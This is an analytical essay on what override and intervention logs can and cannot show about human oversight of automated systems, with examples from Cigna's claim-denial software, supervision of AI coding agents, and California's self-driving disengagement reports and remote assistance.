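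The evidence against this reading comes from interviews rather than from the review times. Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information about the patient. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". A doctor who sees only the codes that the software has already compared can hardly correct its decisions, even with more time.

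Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and said the review takes place after the patient has received care. Cigna also said, in a statement read on air by the US public broadcaster PBS, that the automation gives medical directors time for more complex reviews.

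The last argument has some merit. ProPublica reported that processing a denial normally can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question, and Muney said that Cigna had previously found it cheaper just to pay. Full review of every such claim would probably cost more than it saved. But if the doctor's signature adds nothing, the quality of the decisions depends entirely on the list. Cigna assessed one addition to the list, a test for nerve damage, by estimating that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. A wrong denial saves the company as much as a right one, so these savings are not evidence that the list was accurate.

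A longer review time would not show that a review was adequate either. A ProPublica follow-up, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards that Cigna used to track its medical directors in early 2022. The dashboards allowed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and colleagues told one former Cigna doctor that they could not do the job well in that time. A reviewer can read something in four minutes, but the log cannot show whether that was enough time to find what mattered. When the time is also a target, reviewers have a reason to meet it whatever the case requires.

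Appeals provide a second opinion on whether a decision was right, which the log lacks, but only for the denials that patients choose to appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. If 12,000 of those succeeded, the success rate would be 80%, but the error rate across all 300,000 denials could be anywhere from 4%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if every one was wrong.

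Appeals data does not help to narrow this range. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But many people with strong cases do not bother over a few hundred dollars. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would rather pay the bill than appeal. Which effect is larger probably depends on the size of the bill and the difficulty of appealing, so a change in the reversal rate over time may only reflect a change in who appeals. Patients also do not appeal claims that the insurer has paid, so appeals contain no information about claims it should have refused.

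Appeals can also produce the wrong decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision, partly because the test had found a deficiency, although whether the test was justified depends on what his doctor knew beforehand, not on the result. Anyone measuring errors by the first appeal alone would count this denial as correct, even though the second appeal overturned it.

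A random sample of denials avoids the bias that arises because only some people appeal. If independent doctors examined 400 randomly chosen denials with the full patient files, they could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. That would be more informative than the outcomes of all 15,000 appeals, and it would take far less work than deciding them.

### People who supervise AI agents

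Coding agents produce some of the most detailed records of human supervision, because the software can log every approval and correction. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can also let it run without asking. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use these controls. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%.

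Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working, also become more frequent with experience, rising from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. The first trend alone looks like growing complacency, but one would expect users who had merely stopped paying attention to interrupt less.

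Anthropic's reading is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when the agent asks for permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions by experienced users may only replace refusals they used to make. Refusals and interruptions would have to be added together to show whether experienced users correct the agent more or less often overall. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on agent permissions, gives an approval rate of 93%, but a rate for all users combined cannot show how refusals change with experience. People who reach 750 sessions are also an unusual group, who may have started out more confident or given the agent different work.

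Anthropic's figures for its own staff fit the "better machine" reading more closely. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Reviewers who had grown careless would also intervene less, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the higher success rate. The staff may have contributed to that increase by learning to give better instructions.

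The number of interventions recorded depends heavily on what the log counts as an intervention. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, finds that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. Far more often, they let the agent finish and then asked for a correction, which happened after about 46% of prompts. Interruptions and corrections together came to 50.2%, so a log of interruptions alone would miss about nine-tenths of users' objections. Counting every correction, however, would include many cases in which the agent made no error because the user had changed their mind or had not explained what they wanted.

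OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed.

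This may well be true, but the figure alone does not show it. The share would be the same whether, without help, all of those tasks would have failed or all would have succeeded an hour later. Comparing success rates with and without an intervention wouldn't settle this either, because people tend to step in when a task is going badly, which could make interventions appear to cause failure. To measure the effect of interventions, OpenAI would need to pick some tasks at random and ask its researchers to leave the agent alone on them.

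### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of what happens to review when the volume of work rises. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

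The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

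Percentages make this look like a collapse in human review, but the counts give a different impression. Applying the shares to the growth in volume gives roughly the following for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

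Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number per reviewer hardly changed. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. The number of changes that people either approved without comment or did not look at grew.

He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, to judge whether quality suffered. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Within one or two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than with a new feature there. If human comments had been catching many serious defects, one might expect reverts to rise when the share of changes with comments fell by almost half.

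They might not have risen for several reasons. The AI may have written better code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human reviewers may have kept commenting on the changes that most needed it. Or there may be defects that nobody has noticed. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that revert shares shrink as volume grows. They therefore claim only to have found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. Some doubt remains because they estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, adoption multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8, and they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

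The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merge, fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%. With twice as many pull requests per developer, unmerged changes rose from about two per developer a month to between six and seven. Reviewers may have rejected more bad code, or developers may have abandoned more experiments because AI had made them easier to try. AI-written changes were no less likely to be merged than others by the same developer in the same month, so rejection of AI code is not an obvious explanation.

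Human review fell partly because the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period, so tired or careless reviewers cannot account for the whole decline. Open-source projects show something similar, although no manager sets such a policy there. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI in these projects closed without an explicit review. Someone may still have read them, had no objection, and recorded nothing.

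### Overrides as a limited budget

Three commented reviews a month, whatever the volume of work, looks like a fixed budget of attention. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a good reviewer would use such a budget. In the model, a caseworker follows a standard rule for assigning housing but may override it up to K times in T decisions. At each decision, she sees how much good an override would do, and she should use one only if that gain is larger than the value of saving it for later.

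In the smallest case, a reviewer faces two decisions in turn and can override only one. If she saves her override, she can expect to gain the average amount from the second decision, so she should override the first only if its gain is above average. When gains are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, the average is 50, and she overrides the first decision half the time. When 99 gains in 100 are 1 unit and the other is 1,000, the average is about 11, and she overrides the first decision only 1% of the time.

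If every gain were a thousand times larger, the average would rise by the same factor and the reviewer would make exactly the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for longer sequences and a wide class of distributions, the rate at which an ideal reviewer steps in depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. Even an ideal reviewer's override rate therefore doesn't measure how much her overrides gain. The model does support the idea that a good reviewer may step in very rarely when a few cases matter far more than the rest. However, it assumes that she can see how much each override would gain. A reviewer who can't see this might override just as rarely, but in the wrong cases.

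The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They had to infer the standard rule from past decisions. Overrides in favour of a type of housing were more common when people had recently moved out of it. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the financial year, which the researchers note could be explained by staffing and intake schedules. But the quality of the rule presumably does not change between Monday and Friday, so at least some of the variation in an override rate is unrelated to the machine's errors.

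### Designing a log that can answer the question

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm claiming that people approve its agents' actions should have to show that the approval is real. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, what the screen showed them about the resources involved and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If the approvals are a formality, the paper treats the agent as more autonomous than the firm's policy states. Recording what the reviewer could see is especially useful because, at Cigna, it would have shown directly whether the doctors had a patient's file in front of them.

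The menu of reasons should separate kinds of disagreement that the Medina hospital's log mixed together. Reviewers might choose "the warning is wrong", "the warning is right but the benefit is worth the risk" or "I am following part of the advice", and only with the first are they reporting an error by the machine. For an AI agent, the menu also needs an option for a user who has changed her mind. Reviewers could rate their confidence, so that someone can later check whether confident overrides were right more often. When a reviewer's reason includes a promise to act, such as monitoring a patient, it should link to a record of whether the action took place.

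Each intervention also needs an estimate of severity. For a payment, this is mostly the amount at risk. For a coding agent, the severity scale should at least separate an awkward variable name from a deleted database. Reviewers have an interest in making their catches look important, so someone else should grade at least a sample of them. The firm should then report how many interventions occurred at each severity level, because the average severity can depend on a single case.

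The full distribution of review times is more useful than the average. A reviewer who concentrates on the cases that matter will spend a few seconds on most cases and several minutes on some, and the long reviews should mostly be of cases with more at stake. A reviewer who approves everything will have short times throughout. If cases arrive in no particular order, analysts can also use the log to detect fatigue, because a tired reviewer intervenes less often late in a shift or when the queue is long, while the machine's error rate stays the same.

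Comparing reviewers helps to separate fatigue from improvements in the software, provided the log records which version made each decision. If an update reduced errors, interventions should drop for all reviewers on the day of the update. If reviewers lose interest as they get used to the system, each reviewer's intervention rate should decline from the date they started. To study AI adoption, He and colleagues similarly aligned each developer's record to the month when that developer first used the tools. Differences between reviewers in the same month are also informative, but only if the reviewers receive similar cases. A rheumatologist who dismisses more painkiller warnings than an emergency doctor may be treating different kinds of patients.

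None of these fields shows which errors the reviewer missed. To find them, someone has to recheck a random sample of the decisions she accepted, including any that the system approved automatically on her behalf, preferably without knowing what she decided. The drug-alert studies mostly judged the warnings that doctors dismissed, not the ones they obeyed, so they provide little evidence of how often a doctor gave up the right prescription because of a false warning.

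## Disengagement reports from self-driving cars

Hospitals, insurers and software companies mostly keep their override logs private. For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to submit a similar record every year, and it published the results. Each company reported its test miles and its disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving started by either the car or its safety driver. The number of miles per disengagement looks like a measure of how well the car drives.

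### What companies had to report

In 2012, California's legislature first allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a driver on board. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules in 2014 and extended them to cars without a driver in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. For each disengagement, a company had to report the type of road, describe the cause in plain language, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it.

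The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered a switch to manual driving only if the car had detected a failure of its technology or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately. For a driverless car, the second condition was that safety required someone to deactivate the technology.

The car's software records a detected failure, although the company decides what the software treats as a failure. The second condition, that safe operation required the driver to take over, depends on what the car would have done if she had not. If it would have braked by itself half a second later, the condition was not met, but the driver cannot know that at the time. The company decides afterwards, sometimes using simulation, as Google did for its 2015 report. The rule did not say how close to a collision the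 car had to come, or how sure the company had to be.

Suppose a company's cars drive 10,000 miles and their safety drivers take over 100 times. Five takeovers follow a detected failure, and ten prevent a probable collision. Another 35 are cautious, and 50 are routine, for example because a shift has ended. The company's figure depends on which of these it reports:

| Takeovers that the company reports | Number | Miles per disengagement |
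|---|---|---|
| Detected failures and probable collisions | 15 | 667 |
| Cautious takeovers as well | 50 | 200 |
| All takeovers | 100 | 100 |

The rule's wording excludes the routine takeovers, but a company could defend either of the first two counts. The California DMV has described the rule in different ways, so companies could also interpret it differently. In its yearly announcement, the DMV says that companies reported takeovers caused by a technology failure "or other concerns". Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced the reports in 2026, says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A Verge article about the 2018 reports, reposted by TechYes, warned that companies had "a lot of leeway" in how they reported, which could make the results misleading.

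### The figures for 2025

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California from December 2024 to November 2025, the last full reporting year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). According to the Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. For the previous year, SCVNews, a local news site, reported 4,498,066 test miles, of which 552,895 were driverless. Driverless test mileage therefore grew more than sevenfold in a year.

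Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the 2025 totals for three companies. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes a ballot measure by Uber, which plans to use Nuro's technology in its robotaxis.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
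| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Subtracting the driverless miles from the state total leaves about 4.8 million miles, close to the three companies' 4.7 million. The companies' figures therefore probably cover only testing with a safety driver.

Zoox's figure in the table is three times as good as Waymo's, but the two may not be comparable. Waymo also runs a large commercial service without safety drivers, and the miles it still drives with them may be mostly on new roads or with new software, where takeovers are more likely. If so, a company's figure could get worse because its cars had become good enough to drive alone elsewhere.

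The reports did not cover commercial service. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles for the three reporting years that roughly cover this period, so most of Waymo's driving was not in the reports. *CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required companies to report disengagements in commercial service too, but as of February 2026 the DMV still did not require this.

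### Why Nuro's figure fell

Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog concludes that its cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. That does not follow from an average of 646 miles. If disengagements occurred at random, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none. But the fall is too large to be chance. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in its 2025 miles, and it had 244. If the disengagements were independent, the true rate rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 4. (A single fault that recurred many times would make this range too narrow.)

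Consumer Watchdog treats the fall as evidence of poor technology. Nuro's software may have got worse, but harder roads could produce the same figures. Suppose the car disengages once in 4,000 miles on easy roads and once in 500 miles on hard ones. If Nuro had increased the share of its miles on hard roads from 14% to 74%, its average would have dropped from about 2,000 miles to about 650 with the same software. A company preparing a robotaxi service for San Francisco might make a shift that large.

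Nuro's safety drivers may also have become more cautious, perhaps because the company hired new ones or told them to take over earlier. Or the drivers may have behaved as before while the company began to count more of their takeovers as necessary for safety. Each of these explanations predicts something that an outsider could check with the right data, but the rule did not require companies to report that data:

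| Explanation | What would support it | What the rule required |
|---|---|---|
| Worse software | More takeovers on the same routes with the same drivers | Type of road, but no routes or drivers |
| Harder roads | More of the miles on difficult roads | Miles by car and month, not by type of road |
| More cautious drivers | More takeovers in which the car would have coped | A description of the cause |
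| Changed reporting | The same number of takeovers in all, with more of them reported | Only the reported ones |

The missing mileage by type of road is a particular problem, because without it nobody could turn the number of disengagements on streets and freeways into rates. The reports gave the type of road for every disengagement, but companies did not have to say how far their cars had driven on each type. Adding that figure would have required no judgement from the companies and would have helped test the second explanation.

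It also helps to know whether the driver or the technology started each disengagement. If the technology started most of the additional ones, greater caution among drivers probably didn't cause the increase. But a rise in takeovers by drivers would fit all four explanations.

### Safer cars or less attentive drivers

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the California reports as an example of the more general mistake of treating data collected for monitoring or compliance as if someone had designed it for comparing systems. They report no new measurements, but describe several ways an accurate count can fail to support a claim about safety.

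The number of disengagements may be the wrong measure, because a takeover that saves a pedestrian's life counts the same as one that avoids an awkward lane change. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car shut down its own driving system because of a harmless rounding discrepancy and crashed into a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That disengagement would also add one to the yearly total, although it caused the crash.

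Interpreting a count also requires a suitable measure of how often the event could have happened. The reports included miles, but a car has far fewer chances to make a mistake in a mile on an empty freeway than in a mile through a city centre. Lin and colleagues add that a result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Even a correct figure from sunny suburbs may be little help in predicting how the cars would perform downtown on a foggy night.

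Lin and colleagues also ask who produces the evidence. The company usually has the best information about what happened, but it also has an interest in how it looks. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Lin and colleagues would still include companies in evaluations, because outsiders often lack the data for a serious one, but they ask for disclosure of methods and, where possible, independent checks.

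A company could improve its disengagement figure without making its car safer. It could add easy freeway miles, or move difficult tests to private roads or another state, which the reports did not cover. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. None of this would require a false report, and to outsiders it would all look like better software.

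The figure is even harder to use for judging the safety driver, because it improves when she does her job badly. Suppose a car makes 20 dangerous errors in a year. An attentive driver corrects 18 of them and an inattentive one corrects nine. With the inattentive driver, the car appears twice as good, although 11 dangerous errors went uncorrected instead of two. An uncorrected error that ends in a collision appears in a separate crash report, but no report mentions one that ends in a near miss.

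When a car detects a failure and hands over control, the safety driver's contribution is the difference between driving on safely and whatever the car would have done without her, such as stopping in a traffic lane. She has not caught an error that the car missed. Her contribution may matter very little on a quiet street but could matter a great deal on a freeway.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down exactly what they want to claim, and what evidence the claim needs, before they look at any data. Their proposal is for comparisons between systems, but it would also help in evaluating safety drivers. To claim that safety drivers prevent a certain number of injuries per million miles, an evaluator needs results from the same software on the same roads with nobody on board. The California reports do not include those results.

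### Takeovers under known conditions

Takeover counts are easier to interpret when conditions stay the same. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainees who drove cars in Las Vegas from a control room, using cameras and a steering wheel. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the trainee made a mistake. The trainee takes the place of the machine, but the safety driver's job is much the same as in a self-driving car. The cars belonged to Vay, where Hans works.

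The safety drivers took control 183 times in 14,292 kilometres because of trainees' errors. The rate fell steeply during a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. All the driving took place in one city, in daylight, without rain or snow, and on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Large differences in roads or weather are therefore unlikely to explain the fall, though they might for Nuro.

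Hans and Adamy conclude that the trainees were learning. They are probably right, but the improvement has two other possible explanations. All 25 trainees drove in the first 200 kilometres, but only 16 drove beyond 500. If the weaker ones left early, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Safety drivers may also have waited longer to take over as they came to trust trainees who had driven well. The study includes only takeovers that the researchers considered appropriate, so it cannot show how often a safety driver stepped in without good reason.

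The trainees' rate was about one takeover every 49 miles, about 400 times the rate for Waymo's software. Driving remotely is difficult, and the trainees were beginners, but part of the gap comes from different definitions. Vay's safety drivers also took over when a trainee broke a traffic rule or departed from an announced manoeuvre. California did not require companies to report such takeovers as disengagements unless they were necessary for safety. We can't determine from either set of figures how much of the gap this difference explains.

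### What the reports were good for

In defence of the reports, the DMV says it designed them to give insight into each company's activities, not to compare companies. The Verge article that criticised the companies' leeway also called the reports the public's "best glimpse" of a slow and opaque process. Without them, Consumer Watchdog could not have discovered that Nuro's disengagements more than doubled while its miles fell by a quarter. That finding doesn't explain the change, but it is a good reason to ask Nuro about it.

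The descriptions of individual disengagements were probably more useful than the totals. A reader who found ten similar accounts of trouble at roadworks would have learned about a weakness in the car, even if the company's report was incomplete. Lin and colleagues likewise say that operational data is still useful for detecting incidents and improving systems.

The defence is fair to the reports but does not justify the miles-per-disengagement figure that people calculated from them. Publishing miles and disengagements for every company encourages readers to divide one by the other, and Consumer Watchdog compared Nuro with Waymo and Zoox despite the DMV's warning.

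### The new rules of April 2026

California ended the disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

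According to the DMV, many companies said that disengagements were often discretionary or routine, and so had the weakest connection with safety of the measures under discussion. An earlier draft, the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, records that commenters had asked for reports on system failures instead. Companies have an obvious interest in a smaller count, but they were right that a routine takeover is weak evidence of whether a car is safe. The DMV could have kept those takeovers and asked companies to label them.

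Only some of the new reports still record anything that a person contributes:

| New report | What it records | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Yes, but no other takeovers |
| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it | The rescue |
| Hard braking | The car brakes sharply in autonomous mode on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | None |
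| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | None, but rates require it |

Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Data on hard braking are useful for evaluating the car, since an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, but not for evaluating the safety driver.

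The report on system failures is the closest replacement for the old one, but it may omit the takeovers in which a safety driver matters most. For example, a driver might brake because the software misjudged where a cyclist was going, even though all the sensors and programs were working normally. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from "reliably performing" its share of the driving "on a sustained basis", including situations in which its performance is degraded. One company might argue that a single misjudgement is not a malfunction, while another might report it. The list of possible causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV expects some cases of this kind. Companies now have to decide whether the system failed, rather than whether safety required a takeover, as they did under the old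 rule.

Companies have a reason to decide that a self-driving system didn't fail. Before a company can test ordinary cars without a driver, it has to complete 50,000 test miles with one. Its application must state how many system failures occurred in the previous year. If the DMV takes that number into account, a narrow definition of failure helps the applicant.

Leaving out cautious takeovers also removes evidence about mistaken ones. If a safety driver swerves when the car was about to brake correctly, the company doesn't have to report it unless there was a malfunction or a collision. The new report therefore omits some of the errors that safety drivers correct and some that they introduce.

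The new record is better in other respects. Companies have to give the time of each system failure and its latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres. Analysts could use this to find junctions where cars repeatedly fail. They still could not calculate a failure rate for each type of road, because the report gives only total miles under each permit.

### When help comes from somewhere else

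A driverless car has no driver on board, but people still help it remotely. The new rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car, from a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle. The car keeps driving itself after receiving advice, so there is no disengagement to count.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. With about 43 cars per agent, an agent cannot watch each one as a safety driver would. Agents mostly see cases in which a car has requested help. If a car misjudges a situation with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help, so an agent has little chance to correct the error.

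These staffing figures are not enough to work out how often the cars request help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. The cars would request help about every six miles if the agents were always busy and each request took a minute, but only about every 340 miles if each agent received one request an hour.

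In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Nuro, with 14 questions about remote assistance. Some of the questions were about how often people intervene, according to his office. Waymo told Markey that it keeps detailed records but declined to give the number of requests per mile, calling it "not material", according to another Verge article reposted by TechYes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then urged federal officials to investigate and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency".

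Waymo has a point if most requests are trivial. When remote staff only confirm the software's judgment that a road is closed, they add little, so a high number of requests could make the cars look more dependent on people than they are. But the number matters to anyone who wants to know how well the software drives alone. Waymo's excellent crash record results from both its cars and its remote staff, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the staff contribute without knowing what they do.

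Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are safe enough together. That is the right question for a pedestrian, or for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service, but a company deciding how many assistants to employ also needs to know what the assistants add.

Koopman also says that all robotaxis have remote drivers, which Waymo disputes. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Markey it had never used remote driving on American roads. Some of its staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo says they have done so only in training. Tesla does use remote drivers as a backup, according to the TechYes article, so the same number of interventions would mean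 different things at the two companies.

The new reports will not settle this, because none of those on the DMV's list counts requests to remote assistants. Companies only have to describe how they assign the requests, decide how many assistants to have on duty, and train them. An immobilisation report has to say how people tried to move the car before somebody drove it, so it may include failed attempts to help remotely, but the reports leave out successful ones.

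Under the new definition, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Assembly's paper gives the episode as an example of immobilisation, but it also says that the cars ultimately completed their trips, so many of those stops might not appear in a report.

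A person who monitors a driverless test car from inside could be just as hard to see in the records. The rules define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat. If a monitor in the passenger seat stops the car before it hits something, and it then continues by itself, neither the system-failure report nor the immobilisation report appears to cover her action. The old rule at least listed passengers among the people who could start a disengagement.

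Besides a count of requests, Waymo could use its records to publish how often the assistant's answer changed what the car was going to do, for each type of request. Where a car can wait safely, Waymo could also delay the answers to a random sample of requests and measure how often the car resolved the situation by itself.

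## Replaying interventions to see what would have happened without them

Even a complete record of requests and takeovers would not show what the car would have done on its own, and the person who took over usually doesn't know either. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with people who use Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while they supervise. One driver said of a turn, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Another thought the car would have corrected itself before a head-on collision, but took over because of the consequences if it didn't.

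Companies that test self-driving cars can use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened if a human had not taken over. The car records its movements and what its sensors detect, so engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator, let the software keep driving and see where the car goes.

### How a replay works

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo replayed takeovers from its test driving around Phoenix, Arizona. For each one, the company went through up to four steps:

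1. Load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the sensor recordings, and let the driving software continue from there.
2. Compare the car's simulated path with the recorded positions of everyone else on the road. If they never overlap, the replay predicts no contact.
3. If they do overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
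4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the kind of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

The third step is necessary because other people's recorded movements were responses to what the safety driver did. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed. In the replay, the car slows down and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it, because its driver never had to brake in reality. A real driver would probably have braked. Waymo's model therefore makes the driver behind brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, and uses separate models for trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

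Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software version that was driving the car at the time. A newer version would have made the results look better than they should, because Waymo had already used those takeovers to improve it.

Engineers can also run new software through whole recorded trips, which gives far more simulated driving for the money. But Waymo (2020) considers replays of takeovers more credible, because the software actually drove the car for nearly the whole distance. The simulator has to predict only the few seconds after each takeover.

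### Thirteen contacts in 424,331 miles

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, gave results from such replays in its first report to the California DMV, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Its cars switched to manual driving many thousands of times in 424,331 miles. Google counted 341 of these disengagements as reportable under the state's definition, which left out routine ones. Safety drivers started 69 of those for safety reasons. From the replays, Google predicted that 13 of the 69 would have ended in contact with another object, in two cases a traffic cone.

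| | Number | Share of the row above | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable disengagements | 341 | Unknown | 1,244 |
| Started by the driver for safety | 69 | 20% | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 19% | 32,641 |
| Simulated contacts, without the cones | 11 | 85% | 38,576 |

If there were 5,000 disengagements in all, only one in 385 prevented a contact. Among the 69 that drivers started for safety, about one in five did. The same 13 events can therefore make drivers look almost superfluous or like good judges of danger, depending on which disengagements are counted. The one-in-five rate is also somewhat flattering, because Google used simulation to help decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety, so the 69 probably exclude some that seemed urgent to the driver at the time.

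The 13 contacts do not include any that drivers prevented in the other 272 reportable cases, in which the car detected a failure and handed over control.

In its report for the following year, Waymo (2016) describes the same kind of replay but does not give the number of simulated contacts. Reportable disengagements fell by 75%, from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. Most of that drop came from failures that the car detected, which fell by 89%, while takeovers that drivers started for safety fell by only 19%. Without the number of simulated contacts, an outsider can't tell whether the drivers were preventing fewer collisions than before.

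### What safety drivers prevented in Phoenix

The Phoenix data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues count every touch, including a pedestrian walking into a parked car. They list 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones:

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
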